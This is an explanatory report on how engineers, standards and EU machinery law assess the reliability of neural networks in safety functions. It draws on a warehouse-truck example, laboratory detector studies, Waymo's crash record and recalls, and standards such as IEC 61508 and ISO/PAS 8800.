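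In Knight and Leveson's experiment, joint failures of two programs were about 54 times rarer than failures of a single program. Averaged over all possible pairs, both programs failed together in 13 of the million cases, while a single program failed in 702. If the programs had failed independently, they would have failed together in only 0.36 cases on average, 36 times fewer than the actual number. The programs were short and written by students, so the exact ratios may not carry over to industrial software.

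AI-written programs have the same problem. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), Nogueira and colleagues gave 224 programming problems to twelve AI models and found that programs from different models often failed the same tests. A majority vote of five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

The design of image classifiers can affect how often they make the same errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Sarna and Lin (2025) trained several kinds of model on the same small set of pictures. The errors of two convolutional networks, a common type of image network, were strongly correlated with each other but only weakly with those of other kinds of model. Even a weak correlation matters when misses must be rare. If two detectors each miss one person in 100 and their errors have a correlation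 of 0.1, they both miss about 11 people in 10,000, compared with one if their errors were independent.

Testers can't easily show that the correlation between failures is low enough. Butler and Finelli give the example of two programs that each fail once per 100,000 hours. Both would fail together about once in 10 billion hours if their failures were independent. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would most likely reveal no joint failures, and the engineers could overestimate the system's reliability a thousandfold.

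It's therefore better to measure joint errors directly than to multiply separate error rates. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures for systems that combine several object detectors: the share of detections that at least one detector gets right, and the share that all of them get right. The combined system's reliability must lie between the two under any voting rule, because voting can't recover a person whom every detector misses.

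Redundancy works best when the sensors are likely to fail in different encounters. Low sun can blind the truck's camera but not necessarily its laser scanner. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that using different sensing principles reduces common causes of failure but doesn't eliminate them. Radar and laser sensors, for example, can both fail to distinguish a stationary object from the background. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes software faults, such as frozen or delayed images, that corrupt the data before the system combines them. If the truck's camera and scanner shared one overloaded computer, both could report the worker too late, so the scanner has a separate connection to the brakes.

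### What mathematicians can prove about a network

Formal verification would avoid much of this uncertainty by proving that a network behaves correctly for every input in a defined set. Take a tiny "network" that reads the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and reports a person if 2a − b is above 0.5. For a picture with a = 0.8 and b = 0.5, the result is 1.1. If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, the lowest possible result is

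2 × 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.8

so the network still reports the person. This one calculation covers infinitely many pictures, which no amount of testing could do. If the pixels may change by 0.3, the lowest result is 0.2 and the proof fails.

In a real network, each layer passes its results to the next. A simple method calculates a range of possible outputs for each neuron but ignores how the neurons depend on each other. Suppose two neurons both output the same value a, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always zero, but if a lies between 0.7 and 0.9, the method calculates a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors can build up over many layers until the range is too wide to prove anything. An exact method can avoid them by checking every combination of active and inactive neurons separately, but 50 neurons already have about 10¹⁵ combinations.

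In 2025, the National Academies reported that engineers could certify networks against some kinds of small change to an image, such as a total change in the pixels below a set limit. The report described these kinds of change as highly restrictive and found that the methods did not scale to large, deep networks. In 2026, *Safe-SDL* likewise described verification as still limited for large planning models. The networks may also lack the property that engineers want to prove. The National Academies found that researchers had not got much above 70% accuracy on RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to deliberately misleading changes.

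For the truck, the bigger obstacle is stating what to prove, because nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a crouching worker. A proof can establish that small changes to a known picture won't make the network miss the worker in it, but not that the network will detect a different worker in a new pose. A small network that sets the truck's speed from a few measured distances is a better candidate for proof, because "if anything is closer than 1 metre, the speed must be zero" is easy to state exactly. The proof still assumes that the distances are correct. It's often easier to verify the limiter around a large network than the network itself.

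### False stops, bypassed protection and machines that can't stop

These protections can make a machine less useful. If two detectors each cause a false stop every ten hours and either one can stop the truck, the truck stops needlessly about every five hours. If both must agree before it brakes, most false stops disappear, but the truck hits anyone whom either detector misses. If each detector independently misses one person in 100, the truck hits nearly two in 100. Fraunhofer IKS also found that its safety envelope sometimes intervened when the robot arm would have finished safely by itself, although the institute judged the loss of productivity acceptable.

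Frequent false stops can also make a machine more dangerous, because staff may start switching the protection off. Suppose loose plastic wrapping keeps triggering the truck's scanner, and workers disable it for 1% of operating hours. The scanner then fails to protect people in about 11 encounters out of 1,000, instead of one. To meet the same safety target, the network can miss at most about one in 110 of those people. The designer's limit of one in ten is therefore too lenient by a factor of eleven, and by more if workers disable the scanner when the aisles are busiest.

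A milder response can reduce the temptation. The National Academies suggest that a vehicle which can't identify an object ahead should approach slowly until it can see better. If an uncertain network slowed the truck to half a metre per second, the truck could stop within about 30 centimetres and would still deliver its pallet.

All this assumes that the machine has a safe state. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system in which two programs controlled the signals, and any disagreement between the programs turned the signals red. Trains could wait until someone found the fault. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings, and a large enough disagreement disconnected the system. An aircraft can't wait in mid-air, so this was safe only because the crew had backup procedures for flying and landing without the system.

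Some industrial machines can also be dangerous to stop. If a crane stops suddenly, its load may swing or be left hanging over people. Switching off a reactor's stirrer can let heat build up in one place. For these machines, the backup has to do more than cut the power. A crane's backup may have to move the load to a clear area and lower it, so it must detect where people are standing. Engineers then have to prove that the backup can do this with its remaining sensors, including when the learned component has failed because its camera is blinded.

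## What have industrial tests and real operation revealed?

Researchers at the Fraunhofer IKS institute are developing a camera system intended to stop a robot arm when someone comes near. One of the poses that gave it trouble in the laboratory was a person bending down to tie a shoe, much like the crouching worker whom the truck's network can't recognise.

### A camera that stops a robot arm

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's safety function, which reports whether a person is in the area around the arm. It must not stop the arm for the driverless transport vehicles that share the floor, because the researchers don't regard a collision between a vehicle and the arm as a safety hazard. The operating domain is an indoor production hall where trained workers walk about freely and may carry things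 such as toolboxes. The domain definition also covers light, dust and temperature, and assumes that people walk no faster than 1.6 metres per second.

All the data come from the institute's own laboratory, which imitates such a hall. Three ceiling cameras film the arm from different angles. The researchers looked for scenes that typical detectors handle badly, and recorded more of them whenever they found a new weakness. The detector missed 1,897 of the 7,532 people labelled in the 2,520 test frames, or about 25%. The test set deliberately includes people who are partly hidden or completely covered, so the share missed on an ordinary working day would be different.

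The target is fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours. To reach it, Kurzidem and colleagues suggest combining nine consecutive frames. If the system misses a person only when all nine frames do, and each frame is an independent chance, the probability of a miss is

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 in a million

which is below 10⁻⁵. They state plainly that this requires independent frames and no systematic errors. Their own examples break that condition, because a person tying a shoe stays bent down for much longer than nine frames. If one person in 100 has a pose or an outfit that the detector never recognises, the nine-frame rule still misses at least one person in 100.

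The comparison also mixes units, because the 4 in a million applies to one group of nine frames, while the target is per hour. Suppose the system has one group of nine frames in which to detect a person each time someone approaches the arm. Even if the frames were independent, it would meet its target only if people approached at most about 2.5 times an hour. At 25 approaches an hour, it would exceed the limit tenfold. Collecting nine frames also takes 0.9 seconds at an assumed ten frames per second, and in that time someone walking at 1.6 metres per second gets 1.4 metres closer to the arm.

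The researchers rely on the other two cameras to detect people hidden behind a box, and chose a conventional motion detector as a fallback for unusual poses. The motion detector should notice a worker bending down, but probably not one lying unconscious on the floor. Transport vehicles also move, so the designers have to decide what the arm should do when the network can't identify what is moving. Stopping every time would be safest, but would remove much of the reason for using a network. The researchers left the evaluation of further remedies to another round of development, so the 25% applies to a laboratory detector that is not yet a finished safety function.

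### Railway tracks in fog

A driverless train must locate its track before it can detect whether an obstacle is on the track. In *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, Sahu and Carlan (2024) tested a network that marks track pixels and another that recognises stop signs for a driverless car.

The railway experiment used 8,500 public images taken from the front of trains and trams, of which 4,200 were used to train the network and 1,000 to test it. The score for each class is the area that both the network and the human labels assign to that class, divided by the area that at least one of them assigns to it. The overall score is the average over all classes, and a perfect match scores 100%.

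Sahu and Carlan first measured how well the test images covered the operating domain by counting pairs of labels, such as a fence together with vegetation. The images covered 712 of 714 possible pairs, enough to satisfy a team that stopped at a coverage target. However, the weather labels included only sun, cloud and rain, so the absence of fog could not lower the coverage figure. The researchers then added synthetic fog to every test image and, in a separate test, random noise to imitate a disturbed sensor.

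| Component | Test images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Track | Original | 57.7% average overlap |
| Track | With synthetic fog | 43.9% |
| Track | With random noise | under 5% |
| Stop signs | Original | misses 3.3% |
| Stop signs | With synthetic snow | misses 32.6% |
| Stop signs | With synthetic snow, after a runtime monitor had removed suspicious images | misses 7.9% |
| Stop signs | Altered to produce unusual patterns inside the network | misses 98.3% |

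The fog result is useful because it shows a gap that engineers can fill with real pictures. The 98.3% is harder to interpret, since a picture built to produce unusual activity in a network may look like nothing a camera would record. Sahu and Carlan say engineers should check whether such artificial inputs can occur in the operating domain. They used altered images because they had few resources, and they leave open whether synthetic data can replace collected data. In a real project, they would expect to record data on a test track or in service.

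The overlap score is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose the track fills 10,000 pixels of a picture, and the stretch more than 200 metres ahead fills only 200 of them. A network that marks all of the track except that stretch scores 98%, but the missing 2% is where a fast-moving train most needs to detect obstacles. To turn the score into a dangerous failure rate, engineers would have to relate it to braking distances and count how often the train fails to stop in time.

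The studies by Kurzidem and colleagues and by Sahu and Carlan both found specific weaknesses, but neither gives a failure rate from a working site. One study used a laboratory, and the other used public images with artificial weather. Their percentages can't replace a probability of failure on demand (PFD) or a dangerous failure rate.

### A reactor that needs a warning once a year

A robot arm may have people near it every hour, but a process plant may go a year without a dangerous situation. Suppose 20 similar plants run the network described earlier, which shows a reactor's operators a green or red status, and each plant needs its warning once a year on average. In five years, the network would face about 100 demands. If it warned in time on every occasion, we could be 95% confident that its PFD was below 3%, which lies within SIL 1. Lowering that bound to 1% would take 15 years without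 a failure, with the same network in all 20 plants throughout.

Testing with simulated demands, as was done for the Sizewell B nuclear power station, would be quicker. But regulators there could also rely on extensive analysis of a conventional program, and engineers can't check a neural network in the same way.

Operation still gives the reactor's engineers information that they can't easily simulate. If the network turns red without cause twice a month, they know within weeks that operators will start to ignore it. Small disturbances are also more common than emergencies. If the temperature rises noticeably 50 times a year before the ordinary controls bring it down, engineers can check each time how early the network responded. This tests the network on the early part of a runaway reaction, but not on the boiling or foaming that might follow.

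Good operators make the evidence even scarcer. If an operator notices a rising temperature and opens the cooling valve, the emergency never develops, and nobody can tell whether the network's status would have turned red in time. The plant should record the network's output at the moment the operator acted. If the status was still green when an experienced operator had already seen trouble, the plant should investigate, even if nothing happened afterwards.

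### 271 million miles without a driver

The largest public operating record for machines with learned perception comes from driverless cars. Waymo, owned by Alphabet, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. About 90% of those miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area.

Waymo compares its crashes with those of average human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. Its figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with a serious or fatal injury, while its own cars had about three. Chance alone could easily have made that three a one or a seven, so the reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

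These are the company's own calculations, but they use crash reports that it must file with the regulator, and other researchers can download the data. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports some independent support from an Insurance Institute for Highway Safety study of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes per mile across four cities combined, but a higher rate in Austin. Waymo's own later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two Austin results don't contradict each other, because they cover different periods and kinds of crash, but they show how much can depend on the measure.

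The record also covers a limited range of conditions. None of Waymo's cities gets much snow, and the figures for human drivers leave out freeways. The results vary by city. Waymo's cars had 65% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in Los Angeles and 90% fewer in San Francisco, mainly because human drivers in San Francisco have such crashes far more often.

The total is close to the 275 million miles without a death in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but it doesn't meet their test because Waymo's table combines deaths with serious injuries and the software kept changing.

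### A fault that came with an update

One of those changes made the cars worse at waiting for school buses. In the US, drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars are also designed not to block buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on while the bus was still showing its signals.

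That account comes from Waymo's recall notice, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. The features for keeping out of the way were older than the release, but the behaviour appeared only after the prediction method changed. Waymo found the first known case through its monitoring on 22 September. In October, its engineers found why such events had become more frequent. A corrected version reached all 3,067 cars between 5 and 17 November. The fault led to 12 known traffic citations but no collisions.

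According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo believed the update made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. But the Austin school district told the regulator about five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining others from January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy, because most of the incidents its earlier investigation had identified happened after the cars received it.

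This suggests that the prediction method was not the only cause. Engineers can easily stop looking for other causes of a failure once they find a convincing one. However, the incidents don't show that the remedy made things worse, because the period after the remedy was much longer than the period before, and publicity may have led more people to report incidents.

### Flooded roads and closed lanes

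On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that the car detected water that might be too deep, slowed down and kept going. Floodwater carried it into a creek, and crews recovered it four days later, according to WSOC-TV's *Waymo recalls 3,800 robotaxis after glitch caused vehicles to enter flooded roads* (2026). Crews had pulled another empty Waymo car out of high water in the same city on 4 April.

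The recall covered 3,791 cars, with versions of the system going back to March 2022. The fault may have been present for much of that time without consequences, because cars seldom encounter deep water on fast roads. A systematic fault can go undetected over a very large number of miles if the conditions that trigger it don't occur.

Waymo's robotaxis next had trouble with closed freeway lanes. Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* Five months later, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), six cars in Phoenix drove past signs for closed ramps into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. Waymo restricted freeway driving and then took measures to help its cars respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into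 lanes where construction was under way. According to Waymo, the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or gave more weight to avoiding other hazards.

After those events, Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 cars, updated the cars' software and began to return to freeways on 25 June. The Vietnamese newspaper Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn* reports that eight more cars entered closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November Waymo narrowed the operating domain to keep its cars away from such lanes, but three more cars entered them on 9 November. California then barred the company's cars from its freeways, and Waymo also stopped using freeways in the rest of the US, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions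 or injuries from these events.

A second recall in November followed a collision. Tiền Phong reports that in May 2026 a Waymo car stopped when a police officer directing traffic signalled it to. Passing vehicles then hid the officer. Once the junction ahead looked clear, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle. The software had recognised the signal but stopped applying it while the officer was out of sight.

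With the bus, the flood and the officer, the car had noticed what mattered, so a test of perception alone would have counted all three as successes. The fault was in the steps that followed, sometimes because two sensible rules conflicted, such as stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way. A test of the warehouse truck therefore shouldn't end when the truck has braked. If the truck stops for a crouching worker and a colleague then pushes a tall cart between the truck and the worker, testers need to know whether the truck starts again while the worker is still there.

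A fleet can repeat the same mistake because cars with the same software tend to respond in the same way to the same row of cones. Seven entries into closed lanes in one day therefore expose road workers to danger seven times, but give engineers much less information than seven independent failures would.

### Why miles from different versions don't add up

Whether it makes sense to add up miles driven on different software versions depends on the question. To compare Waymo's injury record so far with that of human drivers, we can count all the miles and all the crashes, whatever software was running. To use those miles to predict how the current software will behave, we need to know that earlier versions had the same weaknesses. The school-bus recall shows that they may not have. The cars could not have revealed a fault introduced by the next release, however many buses they passed correctly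 before August 2025.

The truck example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the old network handled 29,000 encounters without a miss, and a retrained one then handles 1,000 without a miss. Together they reach the 30,000 clean encounters that support the goal of a miss rate below one in 10,000. But if the new network misses one person in 1,000, it still has a 37% chance of completing its 1,000 encounters without a miss. The combined record would then appear to confirm the goal, even though the new network's miss rate is ten times the limit.

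A long record across versions gives some evidence about how well the maker develops and releases them. Waymo describes its published crash data as a check, after the fact, on its process for approving each release. For such a check, it makes more sense to count releases than miles. If the truck's maker had issued 60 versions and none had introduced a dangerous fault, we could be 95% confident that fewer than one release in 20 does so, provided that the maker keeps working in the same way and that someone would have noticed the faults. That is useful to know, but it falls far short of showing that the system misses only one in 10,000 encounters.

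### Learning from near misses

Most of what a fleet can learn comes from events in which nobody got hurt. California authorities have long collected data on one such event, when a safety driver takes control of a test vehicle because of a technical failure or other concern. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) announces the yearly figures. These counts are rough, since a cautious driver may take over unnecessarily and an inattentive one may not take over when needed.

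In the warehouse, the trucks can log every encounter in which the network detected the person only just in time. If one encounter in 50 is such a near miss, ten trucks record about ten a year. A rise to 20 the next year is unlikely to be chance, because a count that averages 10 reaches 20 in only about one year out of 300. Misses are too rare to show such a change. At the permitted rate, ten trucks miss one person every 20 years, and at double that rate they miss one every ten years.

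When the network never detects someone, only that person or a colleague nearby knows that the truck kept coming. The same was true of some of the school-bus incidents, which a school district reported to the regulator. A warehouse therefore needs fixed cameras that save the last few minutes of footage, and an easy way for staff to report a truck that came too close without being blamed for stepping into the lane.

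Someone then has to connect the reports. If one encounter in 10,000 involves a person with a mirror, ten trucks would have one such encounter in 20 years, and the manager may dismiss it as an oddity. A manufacturer with 600 trucks at many sites would receive about three such reports a year and could see the pattern. The reports also need to be connected quickly. In San Antonio, the first flooded-car incident came 16 days before the one that led to a recall.

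### Noticing that conditions have drifted

Drift monitoring checks whether a system's inputs or outputs have changed, gradually or suddenly, since engineers tested it. It works without accident data and often without human labels. The truck could track the average brightness of its pictures, the share of people in dark clothing and the distance at which the network first detects someone.

Suppose that this distance averages 6.5 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres between encounters, and that the site then changes its lamps. A fall in the average stands out clearly once it equals three standard errors:

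| Fall in the average distance | Encounters needed | Time for ten trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 36 | 26 days |
| 0.5 m | 144 | 3.5 months |
| 0.2 m | 900 | 1.8 years |

The monitor on the trucks would reveal a badly lit warehouse within a month, long before the lighting led to a missed detection. It would also detect when winter coats appear or when a camera lens slowly gets dirty. In the reactor, it could show that a pressure sensor now reads slightly lower than its neighbour, which would shift every prediction the network makes.

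An average won't reveal a rare new danger, however. One person with a mirror among 10,000 leaves the figures unchanged, and a person whom the network doesn't detect adds no distance to the average. Engineers also can't tell from a drift alarm whether the change is dangerous. New orange floor markings, for example, may alter every picture without affecting the network's ability to find people.

### Running in the shadow of another system

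In shadow operation, a network receives live data and records what it would do, but does not control the machine. Another safeguard protects people, and engineers compare its responses with those the network recorded.

This could largely solve the problem that a fleet big enough to test the truck would endanger people during the test. Suppose 600 trucks drive slowly for a year with human drivers and the laser scanner as the safety stop, while the camera network records what it detects but does not control the trucks. The trucks would encounter people about 30,000 times, which is as many encounters as the zero-failure test needs. Whenever a driver or the scanner stops for someone the network did not report, engineers review the recording. If one encounter in 1,000 involves a crouching person, the fleet would collect about 30 real examples.

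The comparison can only be as accurate as its reference. Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves a person leaning out from a shelf, whom the driver overlooks and the scanner's beam passes under. If the network misses these people too, none of the three will record them. Engineers would then count no misses in the whole year, although the true rate was ten times the limit. The test therefore also includes reports from staff and the fixed cameras.

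A developer can also run a retrained network alongside the old one, without letting it control the truck, and record where the two disagree. If the new network has started to miss people carrying large boxes, who make up one encounter in 200, ten trucks will record about two or three disagreements a year, and 600 trucks about three a week. This is a good way to find faults that retraining introduced, but it can't find a weakness that both versions share.

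As with recorded data, testers never see what the shadow network's decisions would have led to. In Waymo's school-bus fault, a car stopped for the bus and then wrongly drove on. A shadow version would have recorded the wrong command only if the car carrying it had also stopped for the bus and was still waiting there.

### Extending the operating domain in steps

Operators usually start where a mistake would do the least harm and add operating conditions as their evidence grows. Regulators can formalize this process. In August 2026 the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated safety plan for a larger service area and a new type of vehicle. The truck might start in two fenced aisles on the day shift at half speed, then add the night shift, then full speed, and then the aisle next to the loading doors.

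Each step should change as little as possible. If the night shift and the higher speed begin together and near misses double, engineers won't know which change was responsible. They should also measure the length of each step in encounters with people rather than in weeks. One truck running a new network encounters about four people in a month. Even if the network misses one person in 100, it has a 96% chance of detecting all four.

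Waymo's experience suggests this limitation is real. The August 2025 release reached wide use in mid-September, about a month later, but the first known school-bus event came on 22 September. A gradual release limits how many people a common fault can harm. It protects much less against a fault that needs an unusual trigger, unless the operator creates that trigger during the early steps, for example by parking a bus with its lights flashing on a closed road.

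Operators can also restrict where and when their machines run. On the day of the flood, Waymo used weather rules and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads that might be under water. That took hours, whereas the company was still working on a permanent remedy when it filed its recall notice in May. But the three cars that entered closed lanes after the change of 6 November show that such restrictions work only if someone or something can tell where they apply. A warehouse manager can reliably keep trucks out of the aisle by the loading doors during the hour when the sun is low. It is much harder to keep them out of any aisle where a worker is lying under a shelf to free a jammed wheel, because somebody has to report it first.

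## What evidence do safety standards, the law and certifiers ask for?

The truck's maker has to document why the truck is safe before selling it to a warehouse in the European Union, and for some machines an outside certifier has to agree. Safety standards give engineers an accepted way to gather that evidence. The main standards were written when a machine's behaviour depended on parts that wear out and programs that people wrote.

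### Calculation for hardware, method for software

IEC 61508 treats random hardware faults and systematic faults differently. For hardware, engineers calculate. Suppose a part has λ dangerous failures per hour that only a test can reveal, and technicians test it every T hours. Each failure stays hidden for half that time on average, so

PFD ≈ λ × T / 2

A valve with 2.3 such failures per million hours and a yearly test has a PFD of about 0.01. For a high-demand function such as the truck's stop, engineers add up the dangerous failure rates of the parts. If the camera contributes 0.2 failures per million hours, the computer 0.3 and the brake circuit 0.1, the total is 0.6, which is in the SIL 2 range.

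A network that misses every crouching worker adds ten misses per million hours, but this sum excludes them because no part has failed. The standard deals with systematic faults by recommending techniques for specifying, writing, reviewing and testing the software. How strongly it recommends each technique depends on the SIL.

A safety function has a SIL and therefore a numerical target. The software that carries it out inherits the SIL, but developers don't have to show that the software meets the target. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, call this an apparent oddity. They think developers should routinely show that the target is met, and know of very few cases in which anyone has. The usual excuse is that testing would take too long at the stricter levels, which is often true. Careful development surely reduces the number of faults,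 but an assessor can't work out how many are left from a list of the techniques used.

Learned components make this compromise harder to accept. A reviewer can't read a network's weights as they would read a program, and nobody can write an exact specification of what a crouching person looks like. Developers can follow every recommended technique when writing the training software and still train the network on pictures in which nobody crouches.

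With a neural network, the SIL also applies to more of the software. In a conventional program, developers can put the stop function in its own module, and only that module needs the strictest treatment. Ladkin and Littlewood explain that if developers can't separate the function from the rest of the software, the SIL applies to the rest too. If one network both steers the truck and detects people, the same weights do both jobs, so the whole network needs the strictest treatment.

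The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above, and provides no techniques for checking a training set. Some developers therefore use calculations meant for hardware. For example, Kurzidem and colleagues treated nine video frames like nine parts that fail independently.

### Software that is "proven in use"

An annex of IEC 61508 gives "initial guidelines" for statistically judging existing software by its operating history, using the same mathematics as the zero-failure bound. To claim fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, the upper limit for SIL 3, a developer needs 30 million failure-free hours for 95% confidence, or 46 million for 99%.

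Assessors told Ladkin that many developers just want to enter their numbers and get a SIL. In one typical case, a client wants to use an existing operating system for a SIL 3 function and has logs of about 100 million hours without a failure of that function. Ladkin and Littlewood reject the claim that these logs are sufficient, even though 100 million hours is more than twice what 99% confidence requires.

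They object that the hours are not independent trials. The software retains information while it runs, so one trial lasts from start-up to shut-down, and its input is everything that happens in between. Such a long sequence will almost never occur twice. They also require the inputs and their proportions in the new use to be "identical" to those in the old one, not just similar.

One of their examples shows why. A piece of critical software has a hidden maintenance mode, which a particular combination of inputs switches on. The maker leaves this mode out of the operating history because it has nothing to do with normal use. If that combination occasionally occurs in the new application, the software will fail each time, even though the inputs otherwise match those in the operating history. In another case, a developer assured assessors that a program didn't depend on GPS, but it soon stopped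 working properly after they switched on a GPS jammer.

No real warehouse could meet the condition exactly, but a small difference can do only limited harm. If one encounter in 1,000 at a new site is of a kind never seen at the old ones, the miss rate can rise by at most one in 1,000. That increase would hardly matter for most software, but it is ten times the miss rate allowed for the truck. The condition has to be this strict because the targets are so low.

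Ladkin and Littlewood also require that someone notices every failure, and that nothing left over from one demand affects the next. A function can still use memory within a single demand, such as storing a few temperature readings to see how fast a reactor is heating up, provided it starts afresh each time. By the same reasoning, the truck's network could qualify if it followed a worker for several seconds and then cleared its memory, but not if it kept adapting to the light throughout a shift.

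If the 600 trucks finish their year of shadow operation with 30,000 encounters and no recorded miss, the maker still can't call the network proven in use without showing three other things, each probably harder to produce than the count. The software must not have changed during the year, new customers' aisles must produce the same mixture of encounters, and someone must have been able to notice every miss. The last condition fails when a person leans out from a shelf above the scanner's beam and the driver doesn't see them, because nobody would know if the network missed them too.

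### Documents written for AI

In January 2024 the international standards bodies published a report on AI in safety functions, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469. It distinguishes three uses of AI, all of which the truck's maker might have:

- AI inside a safety function, such as the network that stops the truck for people
- a conventional safety function that guards a machine run by AI, such as the laser scanner on a truck that a network steers
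- AI as a development tool, such as a language model that proposes test scenarios

TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check the first class using existing safety standards. For the second, those standards aren't enough, but engineers can find additional methods to cover what the standards don't. For the third, no adequate methods are known. The truck's network would probably belong in the second class if a simpler safeguard backs it up, although somebody still has to show that the additional methods are adequate. Nemko, a Norwegian testing and certification company, notes that technical reports like this one give guidance and don't set mandatory requirements.

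A new series, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards institute DIN, describes Part 1 as requirements that developers use together with existing functional safety standards. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards institute BSI, describes Part 2 as guidance, and Part 3 will contain examples. The series covers the same three uses as TR 5469 and applies to all types of AI. According to BSI, it includes details on machine learning.

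According to ISO/IEC records, Part 3 was still a committee draft when a round of voting and comments closed on 11 April 2026. In the abstract of a conference talk published by exida, a functional safety company, the speaker says work on the series is taking longer than expected, and asks whether the proposed methods suit the task at all or whether crucial ones have yet to be discovered. The talk also covers how the series fits with the third edition of IEC 61508, which committees have been preparing to replace the 2010 edition.

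Road vehicles have their own document, ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024. It builds on the standards for faulty car electronics and for dangers that arise when nothing is broken, and extends them to errors in an AI component's output. Its most useful idea for the truck is that developers should treat a data set with the same care as any other part of the design, by specifying what it must contain, checking that it does, and keeping it up to date. A requirement might be "at least 500 different people crouching behind objects, a fifth of them in low sun". A reviewer can check whether the data set meets this requirement, even though nobody knows whether 500 is enough.

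| Document | Status | Test data and scenarios | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, second edition | Published in 2010 | For existing software, operating records that match the future use | A target for the whole safety function, with no duty to show that the software meets it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Published in January 2024 | Advice on methods | None that binds anyone |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 | Part 3 was a committee draft in April 2026 | Requirements on methods and techniques | Works alongside existing standards, which supply the targets |
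| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in December 2024 | Data sets that developers specify, check and maintain | Depends on the vehicle's own safety targets |

So the maker has to derive the truck's limit of one miss in 10,000 from the risk to people in the warehouse and from the SIL, because the limit can't come from the AI documents.

### What European machinery law requires

EU product law sets general safety requirements and leaves most technical detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A product that follows such a standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. Following the standard is voluntary, but a maker who chooses another solution has to show that it meets those requirements.

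The main law for the truck is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. It replaces a 2006 directive from 20 January 2027, and until then makers sell machines under the old directive. The regulation covers factory robots, warehouse trucks and machinery mounted on trains, but not trains themselves, so a network that watches the track for a driverless train falls under other laws.

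Two of its provisions affect retraining. The maker's risk assessment must cover planned software updates and any intended change in the machine's behaviour over its life. Anyone who later makes a change the maker did not plan must have the machine's conformity assessed again if the change creates or increases a risk that calls for significant new protection. A warehouse that retrained the network on its own recordings could therefore take on a manufacturer's duties. But it might not find out whether retraining had increased the risk until the truck failed to stop for someone.

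For most machines, makers assess conformity themselves. A summary from the European Parliament lists six categories that a third party must always assess. Two of them cover machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that ensures a safety function, one for components sold separately and the other for systems built into a machine. A machine doesn't need a third-party assessment just because it includes a component that a certifier has already assessed.

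Few standards exist to help with these assessments. According to the minutes of the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), the Commission requested standards for AI safety features in January 2025. Three months later, the representative of the European standards bodies knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI. He thought this might be because few machines seemed to use AI for safety. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability.

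### Does a network that has stopped learning still evolve?

The truck's network learns only in the developer's laboratory, and its weights stay fixed between updates. If such a network doesn't count as "self-evolving", this category doesn't require the maker to go to a certifier.

The ordinary meaning of the words supports the maker, because something that evolves by itself changes, while a fixed network keeps giving the same answer to the same picture. The introduction to the Machinery Regulation also exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving", and a maker could argue that this describes a network that has finished training.

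But the same sentence describes the exempt software as "programmed only to execute certain automated functions", and nobody programmed the way the truck's network recognises a person. The introduction also lists opacity and dependence on data among the reasons these systems need outside assessment, and both apply equally to a fixed network and to one that keeps learning.

Certifiers have tended towards the broader reading. The Danish Technological Institute's *Type examination of machines that use AI for safety functions* notes that the term has no official definition. The institute's own working definition covers any machine learning that operates on generalisations from data, whether the training takes place before or during use. Intertek (2025) likewise focuses on what a system can do and not on when it learned. (Both companies sell assessments of this kind, so they benefit if more machines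 need one.)

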